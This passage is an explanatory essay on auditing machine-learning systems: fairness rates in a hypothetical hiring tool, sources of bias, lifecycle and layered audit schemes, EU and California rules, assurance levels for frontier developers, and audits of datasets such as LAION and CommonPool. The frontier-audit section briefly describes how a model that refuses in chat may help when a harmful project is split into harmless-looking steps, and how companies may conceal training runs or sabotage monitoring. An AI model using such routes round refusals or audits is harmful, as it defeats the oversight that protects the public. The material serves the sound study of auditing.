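# Auditing machine-learning systems stage by stage, as a whole, or after harm

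## The stages of a machine-learning system and the kinds of audit

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Employers, hospitals, lenders and courts use such software to make or inform decisions about people. To audit it is to examine it against a stated standard and reach a finding that others can rely on. Auditors can examine the data from which the program learned, the trained model, the finished product in use, or the record of a case that went wrong. People disagree about which of these deserves the effort, and part of the disagreement depends on how the software is built.

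### From old applications to new interviews

One hypothetical example is a tool that scores and ranks job applicants for employers. The trade publication CIO Dive describes some commercial tools that predict a candidate's likelihood of success and others that sort candidates into classes by skill or aptitude.

Its makers first collect several years of past applications from client firms, with a record of what became of each applicant. This data leaves out people who never applied to those firms. The makers then label the data, which means choosing the outcome the model will learn to predict. "Was hired" is easy to obtain, but it reflects the judgement of past recruiters, good or bad. "Did well in the job" is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it exists only for people who got the job.

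The makers license a pre-trained language model, which another company trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They did not choose that text and may never see it. They then adapt the model by training it further on the labelled applications, until it turns a résumé and a job description into a score from 0 to 100.

Whether a score leads to an applicant's rejection depends on the steps that follow it. An employer sets a threshold, say 70, and recruiters don't open files that score below it. The interface lists the remaining applicants in order, twenty to a page. A recruiter with an afternoon for the task reads the first page, perhaps skims the second, and invites some of those applicants to interview. Those hired supply next year's training data.

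This sequence is the pipeline, and each step in it is a stage. Three stages matter most for auditing: the dataset, the pre-trained model and the deployed system, which includes everything people build around the model for a particular use, from the adaptation to the recruiter's habits. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) divides the pipeline more finely, into eight transitions at which bias can enter. They run from the world to the data, through the choice of population, sample and variables, to patterns, predictions and decisions, and then back to the world. In the ranking tool, using "was hired" as the label introduces bias early in the pipeline, and the threshold acts at the transition from prediction to decision. Researchers have also grouped such entry points into seven sources of harm.

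### What makes an examination an audit

Suppose an engineer runs a test, or evaluation, by feeding the tool a thousand pairs of résumés, each pair identical except for the applicant's name, and finds that women's names score two points lower on average. The test becomes part of an audit when someone with no stake in the result has set the acceptable gap in advance, has checked that the tested version is the one employers use, and signs a finding. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction, with tests supplying evidence of behaviour and an audit judging whether that evidence supports a defined claim within a stated scope. *Audit Cards* (2025) also treats the evaluation as the assessment that auditors run within an audit.

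An audit has a standard, evidence, some independence and a finding. Authors disagree most about how independent the auditors must be. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, a survey of 341 academic papers, require only that the auditors be operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system; they may work for the same company. Aviation requires more independence. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, list three conditions from aircraft certification: the auditors come from outside, the process is traceable to a standard, and the evidence comes from the same level as the requirement, so that a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. They note that work called AI auditing often lacks independent oversight.

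*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading auditors' independence instead of declaring it present or absent. Professional codes focus on personal and financial ties. But much of the evidence in an AI audit is logs and reports that the system generates and its provider could alter. A yes-or-no rating would hide that an auditor with no financial ties to the vendor can still depend entirely on its logs.

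### Who audits, and what they can see

The four common kinds of auditor are the developer's own staff, third parties working for a fee, regulators, and outside researchers, a group that can include journalists and campaign groups. These auditors differ in what they can see.

With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and read outputs, such as résumés and the scores they receive. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals. The examples in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) are samples of internal logs and the raw numerical values that a model computes before it produces an output. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal activity and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The fullest version also includes access to the training data.

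Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, match each type of auditor to a level of access. Internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box access, regulators either of the two, and outside researchers only black-box access. For the ranking tool, the vendor's staff could retrain the model without a suspect batch of applications and compare the scores, while a university researcher could only submit made-up résumés and observe the results. These arrangements are usual but not fixed, and how much access is enough is a separate dispute.

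Birhane and colleagues call any auditor who has a contract with the organisation under audit "internal", including a consulting firm that the vendor hires. Such a firm can also count as independent under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which bars employers from using a tool unless an "independent auditor" has audited it for bias within the past year. As LexBlog summarises the rule, the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in it. The employer or the vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

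### Four rates

The standard in an audit is often a number. In an invented example, 200 people apply through the ranking tool, 100 from each of two groups, and someone knows which of them could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |
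| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 38/56 = 0.68 |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | 8/56 = 14% | 14/38 = 37% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects. The false discovery rate is the share of selected applicants who are unqualified.

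By the false positive rate the tool treats the groups alike. It also selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants in each. Yet the impact ratio is 0.68, and an employer who interviews the selected applicants from group B will find more than twice the proportion of unsuitable people. None of this is an arithmetical accident. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified, *t* for the share of qualified people selected and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

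false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and *p* differs, the false discovery rates must differ too, except when the tool produces no false positives or selects no qualified applicants.

In a well-known dispute, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had higher false positive rates for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that analysts who have not first settled on a criterion can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. The meaning of "positive" also depends on the setting. A false positive in court harms the person flagged, while one in hiring mostly harms the employer, and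 the applicant who is harmed is the qualified one the tool rejects, a false negative.

The rates also require different data. Selection rates and impact ratios need only counts of who applied and who was selected. The false positive rate requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers almost never learn. New York's rule uses impact ratios, which Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* explains are calculated by dividing each demographic category's selection or scoring rate by the highest one. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets the auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and requires a count of the people whose category is unknown. The rule sets no passing score, so by the strict definition of an audit, it requires a measurement but leaves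 readers to choose the standard.

Many readers judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on how employers select staff. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). According to the agency's summary of the plan, quoted by National Law Review, the change does not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines, so the 0.8 figure will probably survive as a rule of thumb. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the underlying legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.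 A ratio of 0.68 is a reason to ask that question, but even a ratio of 1.00 would not answer it.

### Faults and harms

A fault is a defect in a stage of the pipeline. A harm is an injury or unfair outcome for someone the system is used on. Either can occur without the other.

A ranking tool's training data might include marks from managers at one client firm who habitually marked down applicants over fifty. An auditor who inspected the data would correctly report that they were biased. But suppose the only employer using the tool runs a scheme for new graduates, and every applicant is in their early twenties. The bias would not affect how these applicants were ranked against each other, so an auditor who looked at outcomes would correctly report no age discrimination. If the employer started using the tool to hire experienced staff, the bias would begin to do harm on the first day, without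 any change to the model.

In an example of the opposite case, the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, but the women's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), a gap the developer regards as small. One employer sets a threshold that half the men pass. About 42 percent of the women pass it, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. A second employer has few places and sets a threshold that 5 percent of the men pass. Only about 3.3 percent of the women pass it, and the ratio is 0.65. Both employers use the same model, each applies its threshold equally to everyone, and a strict threshold is a normal response to having few places.

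The same gap in scores is serious for one employer and tolerable for the other, even if the gap itself is considered the fault. Nobody could have told for which employer it was serious by examining the model alone.

Engineers in older industries know this problem. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration, saying that Boeing updated and deployed the flight-control software without adequate review and that pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. The software also had a design defect, since it relied on a single sensor. Still, inspecting the code would not have revealed the pilots' lack of training.

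### Words with two meanings

In software engineering, an end-to-end test runs the assembled product from input to output. Some writers on AI use "end-to-end" in that sense. Others mean an audit that follows development from start to finish, a usage that *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) attributes to Raji and colleagues. Galdon Clavell's "end-to-end" audit combines the two by covering how the system is made and inspecting it in its actual setting. Below, "end-to-end" refers to the assembled system, including its effects on people, and an audit that follows the development process is called a lifecycle audit. The distinction matters in practice because tools for testing assembled systems are scarce. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57 percent of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and 3 percent target the full system.

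"Post hoc" is equally ambiguous. It can describe any audit of a finished system, which Birhane and colleagues call *ex post*, meaning after widespread adoption and use. In the narrower sense, which is more useful here, a post hoc audit begins after a harm or an incident and works back to its causes. A yearly check on a hiring tool that nobody has complained about is an end-to-end audit, not a post hoc one.

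Auditors can audit the deployed system in two ways. In a stage audit, the auditor holds the model fixed and examines what deployment adds, for instance by giving recruiters the same scored applicants in two different layouts and comparing whom they invite. In an end-to-end audit, the auditor follows real applications through the whole process and counts who gets an interview. The layout experiment can show that page breaks affect whom recruiters invite but miss a bias in the scores, while the interview count reflects both influences without separating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the mistake of judging a whole system from one part of it "abstraction error".

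Supporters of stage audits want to catch faults at the stage where they arise, before they harm anyone. Others would test the finished system by its outcomes, because those are what affect people. A third group would concentrate on investigating harms after they occur. They disagree about four things: whether faults in earlier stages predict later harm, whether a system is sound if each of its stages is, whether anyone can trace a harm to a single stage, and how much access and honesty each kind of audit needs to work.

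## The case for auditing every stage

People who favour stage audits point out that one bad outcome can have several possible causes, each needing its own repair. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two invented colleagues. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She retrains it with records of more women who had heart attacks, and it performs better for women. Her colleague trains a model to predict from résumés how suitable candidates are for laboratory technician jobs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model rates women lower than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model does not improve.

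The heart-attack data contained too few women, while the hiring data contained ratings from people who marked women down. More such ratings could only repeat the pattern. An auditor who compared results for men and women would have found a gap in both models but would not have learned which repair would work for each.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag describe the pipeline as a series of functions. (Their letters are unrelated to those in the false discovery rate formula.) In the ranking tool, let *X* be applicants' real abilities and *Y* how well they would do the job. A sampling function *s* selects people from the population. Two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, then replace *X* and *Y* with things that someone can record: *X′*, the words on a résumé, and *Y′*, whether a client firm hired the person. Training produces a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*, although the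 developer wants to predict *Y* from *X*. Another function, *k*, scores the model on test data. Finally, *h* combines the model's output with everything else that affects the case, such as a recruiter's judgement, to produce a decision.

Harm can enter at each point, and Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of it.

| Source | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself, even with perfect data | Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
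| Representation bias | The choice of population, or *s* | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, come from the United States and 1% from China. Models trained on it recognise a "bridegroom" less well in pictures from Pakistan or India |
| Measurement bias | *r* and *t* | Courts' risk tools use arrests to stand for crimes, but police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily |
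| Aggregation bias | *f*, when one model serves groups that differ | General language tools misread the posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, for instance by taking a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
| Learning bias | The goal that training pursues | Developers who shrink a model to save computing power lose more accuracy on rare kinds of people than on common ones |
| Evaluation bias | *k* and the test data | Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so good scores hid poor results for them |
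| Deployment bias | *h* | Judges use tools that predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence |

An auditor can use this scheme to work out which repairs might work. Collecting more data changes *s* but can't correct a fault in *r* or *t*, because every new record passes through the same faulty measurement. That is why the second colleague failed. Choosing a better label would not have helped the heart-attack model. Removing the influence of group membership from predictions probably won't fix aggregation bias either, because it arises when groups need different treatment.

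The sources overlap in practice. For example, learning bias makes under-representation worse, so a more even sample may relieve both. Deployment bias is especially hard to repair because institutions and individual decision-makers, whom developers seldom control, determine *h*. The scheme is a classification built on examples, and Suresh and Guttag did not test whether auditors who use it find more faults than auditors who don't.

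### Repairing the cause

Developers often respond to an unfair model by choosing a fairness metric and forcing the model to satisfy it. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue that this often has little practical effect and can even widen the gap it is meant to close. They propose that developers instead list the choices along the pipeline that could have caused the unfairness, change the most likely one, retrain the model, and measure again. Developers would repeat this until the result is acceptable and keep testing after deployment.

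Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool lowers the threshold for women until the impact ratio reaches 1.00. Recruiters who read only the first page of twenty applicants will still see mostly men, because the scores haven't changed and the lower threshold adds women at the bottom of the list. If the label "was hired" caused the disparity, replacing it may move women up the list as well as over the threshold.

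American law is another reason to look for the cause. Discrimination law restricts the use of protected attributes, such as sex or race, to make decisions, and a separate threshold for each sex uses one. Black and colleagues point out that a team can instead use those attributes to compare candidate models and pick the least discriminatory one. The investigators who examined the lender Upstart's model for racial discrimination did this, though they looked for alternatives only by changing the input variables.

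But finding the cause takes skill. One of Black's co-authors ran an exercise with 37 students in a graduate course on the ethics of machine learning, who had all taken at least one earlier class in the subject. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, the students formed teams, chose a field such as lending or child welfare, and had half an hour to propose causes and remedies for a harm in that field. The child-welfare team blamed harm to Black families on a form that offered only three racial categories, but Black and colleagues see no plausible way this could have produced the disparity. The lending team suggested "biases of developers". Several teams blamed biased data and recommended collecting more of it, the same mistake the second colleague made.

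The students worked quickly and without access to a real system, so the exercise is weak evidence of what a professional auditor with logs and retraining runs could do. It does show that a diagram of the pipeline isn't a method of diagnosis, which Black and colleagues also conclude. They surveyed the research on fairness and found that most of it concerned the modelling stage, with far less on how developers formulate the problem or monitor the system in use.

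### One model in many products

A stage audit of a pre-trained model can help everyone who builds on it. Suppose 200 vendors use the same language model and each could patch a certain fault in its own product for $20,000, or $4 million in total. A single repair by the model's developer would save money if it cost less than that, and it would also reach vendors who would never have noticed the fault.

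Bommasani and colleagues, who coined the term "foundation model" for models that developers can adapt to many tasks, distinguish intrinsic biases, which are properties of the model, from extrinsic harms, which people suffer in a particular use. The economic argument depends on the assumptions that the intrinsic bias survives adaptation and causes extrinsic harm in enough products to justify the expense, and that repairing it changes nothing else. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, cite a rule of thumb from software engineers that in machine learning "Change Anything Change Everything", because a model mixes all its data together. After an upstream repair, the 200 vendors would still have to retest their products, and some might find that their products had become worse.

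*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) holds a developer responsible for taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable risks in the stages it controls, even though it can't control everything that turns a model into a cause of harm. Many would object that auditors should examine only applications, since only applications affect anyone, but the paper calls this a false dichotomy.

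A large part of the case for stage audits is that they help assign responsibility. If an auditor reports only that the ranking tool has an impact ratio of 0.68, the employer can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the language model, and that model's developer can say it never intended the model for hiring. An auditor who finds a problem in the label or the threshold can identify the choice that caused it and the firm that made that choice. Mökander and colleagues mention a study of commercial software that classified faces by gender and made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The suppliers quickly improved their products after the study came out, and Mökander and colleagues attribute the original errors to inadequate risk management. The suppliers could evidently have fixed the problem earlier. But outsiders got them to act by testing finished products, so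 supporters of outcome audits can cite this case too.

Some faults are wrong even if they cause no trouble downstream. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and a developer whose training data includes them has a problem even if no model reproduces one. The same goes for private records that a company had no right to collect. Researchers have recovered names and social security numbers by prompting language models, but the people concerned had grounds for complaint before anyone tried. An audit that only counted who gets a job interview would not find either fault.

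Finally, an auditor who works alongside the developers can recommend changes before launch, or recommend against launching. Raji and colleagues observe that outside audits tend to take place after deployment, when the system has already harmed people.

### Raji's lifecycle audit

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR, a lifecycle audit that a company's own staff carry out, and named it after the initials of its five steps. They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

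During *scoping*, the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it should meet, but hardly examine the system itself. They write an ethical review of the proposed use and an assessment of its social impact. The photo booth can at worst annoy or exclude customers, whereas an error by the screening tool can break up a family or leave a child in danger.

In the mapping stage, auditors record who built which part and interview those people, because individually sensible decisions can cause problems together. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. For the booth, the list includes customers who smile differently or not at all, such as some autistic people and people from cultures where people are expected not to smile in formal photographs.

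*Artefact collection.* The auditors gather the documents that development should have produced. A datasheet describes how a dataset was made and what it contains, and a model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's datasheet shows that only about 22 percent of the faces belong to people over 46. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

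In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is.

In the reflection step, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping step and agree on a plan with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and ask customers for permission before using it. It could then go ahead with the detector, but it might pause or cancel the child-abuse tool.

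All the documents go into a design history file so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions, a practice Raji and colleagues take from medical device makers. Both clients in their examples are fictional, and the examples demonstrate the procedure but do not show how many faults it would catch. The procedure also does not define what counts as passing. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be, and leave the answer to future standards. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and regard internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

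### Mökander's three layers

Mökander and colleagues want independent outsiders to audit large language models, but in cooperation with the developer. They divide the work into governance, model and application audits because one company trains a model and many others adapt it.

In a governance audit, auditors examine the company that develops the model. They check how it manages quality and risk, document how it developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, internal papers and training data. The company's directors receive the full report, and the auditors can prepare extracts for regulators and for firms that build on the model.

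The model audit takes place after initial training and before anyone adapts the model for a particular use. Auditors can't test every future use, so Mökander and colleagues recommend testing properties that relate to a known social risk, carry over to later applications, and can be measured with existing tools. They suggest performance, robustness to unusual inputs, resistance to the extraction of training data, and truthfulness. One tool available in 2023 was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas. They warn that a high score on it wouldn't show that a model was truthful in a specialised field. They also recommend reviewing the training data.

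Application audits cover the products. Auditors first ask whether the intended use is legal and whether the developer designed the model for it. They then assess the product's effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Although they advocate upstream audits, Mökander and colleagues assign discrimination mainly to this layer, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction.

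The proposal differs from three separate audits because the auditors exchange results. If the model audit finds that the language model handles non-standard English badly, the auditor of the ranking tool must check whether the vendor allowed for this. If logs from the ranking tool later show trouble with foreign qualifications, that information goes back to the model's developer, and the governance auditors check that the company has a way to act on it. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for every provider of large language models, and use application audits more selectively.

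Mökander and colleagues leave open who should conduct these audits. Private firms that depend on their clients' goodwill may collude with them, while a government agency might be slow. The usefulness of the model layer also depends on whether its measures capture the properties they are named for, and Mökander and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully solve this problem for properties such as truthfulness.

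### Stage duties in law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties in a similar way. It classes hiring tools as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine the system's datasets for likely biases and ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Under Article 11, the provider must complete technical documentation before the system goes on the market and then keep it up to date. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance after sale. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. Article 53 requires their developers to document training and testing, inform the firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model and test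 it with hostile inputs.

For the ranking tool, the language model's developer is responsible for the duties in Article 53, and the tool's vendor is responsible for those in Articles 10, 11 and 72. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties on most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

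The Act requires much of the evidence that a stage auditor would need, but it seldom requires an auditor. For example, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. While the law was still a draft, Mökander and colleagues noted that the Commission was considering whether to class large language models as high-risk. They expected that classification to bring in independent assessors. The final Act instead set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

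Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give the AI Office a safety framework. The framework describes how the company identifies and limits catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. They must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

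Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The grades cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" commit a company to little that an auditor could check or report as breached.

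### From the stage to the company

When the law makes a company's own framework the standard, the company is the natural thing to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for company-level audits of the developers of the most capable models. It also describes four forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from one part.

The auditors may examine a public product while the company runs a riskier version internally. They may test a configuration that the company changes the following week, for instance by giving the model a new tool. They may find that a model refuses to help with a harmful project in a chat window, but miss that it would help if software split the work into harmless-looking steps. Or they may approve the security of the public service while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards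 the auditors checked.

To convey how far an audit rules out such errors, *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
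| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, part of the training data, staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any process | Collusion; sabotaged monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
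| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, data and premises at short notice, with tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements on trust. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. At AAL-4, they borrow from arms control and assume that the company may be actively trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The forecasts were the first half of 2026 for AAL-2 and, with heavy investment, possibly 2027 for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

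This approach changes the argument for stage audits. Auditors still examine the dataset, the model and the deployment, and at AAL-3 they can look at all three. But they no longer treat a clean result at one stage as enough for others to rely on. They also need to know what else the company is running and whether its staff follow its written procedures.

### Cost, checklists and missing records

Many small vendors could not afford even the cheapest level. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes these levels for companies that spend enormous sums on a single model, so the figures don't apply directly to a hiring tool, but cost is still a problem there. Mökander and colleagues decided against adding governance audits of the firms that build on language models because there are so many of those firms. Their scheme is therefore least thorough where products reach people. Raji and colleagues allow a lighter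 version of their procedure when the stakes are lower, but don't say which documents an auditor could safely omit.

Critics also object that an audit of procedure rewards paperwork. A vendor can produce a datasheet, a model card and a signed impact assessment for a tool that ranks people badly. Raji and colleagues recognize this danger and advise auditors to avoid yes-or-no questions and ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies because they don't want to suggest that a complete set exists.

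Better questions don't help if the developer chose the wrong standard. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, note that there are more than twenty ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning system, and that many of them conflict. An auditor who only checks a system against its developers' own definition of quality will miss whatever that definition leaves out. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest asking the developers to argue in writing that the system is good enough to use, and then challenging the argument's assumptions. They also let auditors devise their own tests, although this makes audits harder to compare.

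They tried their procedure on two real projects, and in both cases part of the pipeline was unavailable. One was a system that recommends settings for a safety-critical mechanical component to the engineers who calibrate it. The system was almost ready for the market, and when the auditors asked for the data and all the models from its development, some were no longer accessible. The other was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. During physical exercises, the robot monitors the patient's face and stops if the expression suggests pain. That project was still in early research and hadn't yet produced the data and models that an audit would need.

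For the calibration system, the auditors could examine the specification, the management of the models and the deployment. They found that the interface gave engineers a ranked list of settings without indicating how uncertain the ranking was. To learn whether engineers just accepted the top entry, the auditors proposed recording which settings engineers chose and running trials with the list shuffled. For GARMI, they could mostly only specify which records the team should start keeping, and point out that the module had to be shown to comply with data-protection law because it films patients' faces and bodies.

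Benbouzid and colleagues propose publishing a map of the pipeline that marks which phases the auditors examined and which they couldn't, much as programmers report "test coverage". The map would stop a company from presenting a partial audit as a complete one. But it wouldn't show how thoroughly the auditors examined each phase, so a quick look at a datasheet could get the same mark as a month of work on the data.

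Missing material limited both pilots, even though they took place within the auditors' own consortium and the people under audit cooperated. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early, because compliance costs more and causes are harder to trace once development is over. A company that builds its own model can follow that advice. The vendor of the ranking tool can keep good records of its labels and thresholds from the first day, but it licensed a finished language model, and the only records of that model's development are the ones its developer chose to keep.

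## How a training dataset is audited

An auditor with access to a training dataset traces where it came from and who has rights in it, describes the people and things in it, and checks its labels. The auditor then searches for illegal, private and hateful material, looks for duplicates and leaked test questions, and finds out what earlier filtering removed. This work can establish what the dataset contains, what rights its holder has, and whom it leaves out, but not what a model will learn from it.

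Most developers of commercial models keep their training data secret. Many auditors therefore study open datasets and try to generalise from them, as Birhane and colleagues note in their survey of AI auditing. Two prominent open datasets are LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, counts more than 5.85 billion entries in it, and CommonPool has 12.8 billion. Each entry contains a link to an image on the web and the text that a website attached to it, which serves as a caption. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

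### Provenance and licences

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, traced how CommonPool was built. Its compilers started from copies of the web that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, made between 2014 and 2022. They extracted image links and captions and downloaded 16.8 billion images. They then discarded images that software flagged as unsafe and removed duplicates of images in their test sets. They published only a table of the remaining links and captions, so anyone who wants the images has to run a script that downloads them again.

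The licence permits commercial use, although the compilers say they intended the dataset for academic research. The licence covers only the table. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, and the people in it may have rights of their own. European data protection law applies to personal data even if it came from a public website, while California's privacy law exempts some "publicly available" information.

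The same split between a dataset and its contents appears in newer datasets. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes a dataset built from records that a web-scraping tool sent back to its makers by default. The dataset's licence covers the released files but not the web pages behind them. Users could switch the reporting off, but nobody asked them to agree to publication. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which documents a collection of German academic web pages, points out that an author doesn't necessarily consent just because a page is public or a crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated crawlers may collect. The collection's compilers released links and descriptions but no archived text.

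Permission can also change after collection. When Hong and colleagues ran CommonPool's script in April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links failed, and in 19 percent of those failures the server refused permission. Some of the refused images opened when the researchers tried them by hand, so the sites were probably blocking the script. The captions and links remain in CommonPool's table.

If a developer keeps its data secret, an auditor may have only the public summary that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a way to score these summaries field by field. The criteria include whether the developer gives exact collection dates and describes the languages, regions and demographic characteristics of the material. They also include whether the information is accurate, which an outsider without the data can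 seldom judge.

### People and labels

To describe who is in a dataset, auditors count the people in each group and need a reference population to compare the counts with. For the ranking tool, it is useful to compare the applicants in the data with everyone who could do the jobs, including those who never applied.

Some dataset compilers now supply counts themselves. *MONET* (2026), which documents a large image dataset, lists gender, age, skin tone and geographic or cultural origin for individual images. A model inferred these details from the images, so an auditor should check a sample by hand before relying on them.

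Hong and colleagues searched a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries for the names of about 48,000 living people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. About 113,000 entries named at least one of them, mostly Americans and Britons, and Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as anyone else's. The search therefore shows which famous people appear most often in the captions, but it provides little information about everyone else.

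To find out whether labels are accurate, an auditor can ask people to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, then count the disagreements. This check matters more when a model wrote the labels. GPT-5-nano wrote the target answers for part of the ScrapeGraphAI dataset, and the compilers warn that the answers have the right format but that no human verified them.

Accurate labels can still record the wrong thing, as "was hired" does in the ranking tool. Similarly, a well-known health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Relabelling wouldn't reveal either problem. The auditor has to ask the developers what they wanted to predict and compare their answer with what the labels record.

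### When a random sample is enough

Random samples work well for finding faults that are fairly common. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, used them to look for hateful captions in LAION-400M, which has 400 million entries, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They sampled 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' files, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A program called pysentimiento then separately estimated the probabilities that each caption was hateful, targeted a particular group or was aggressive. They counted a caption if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

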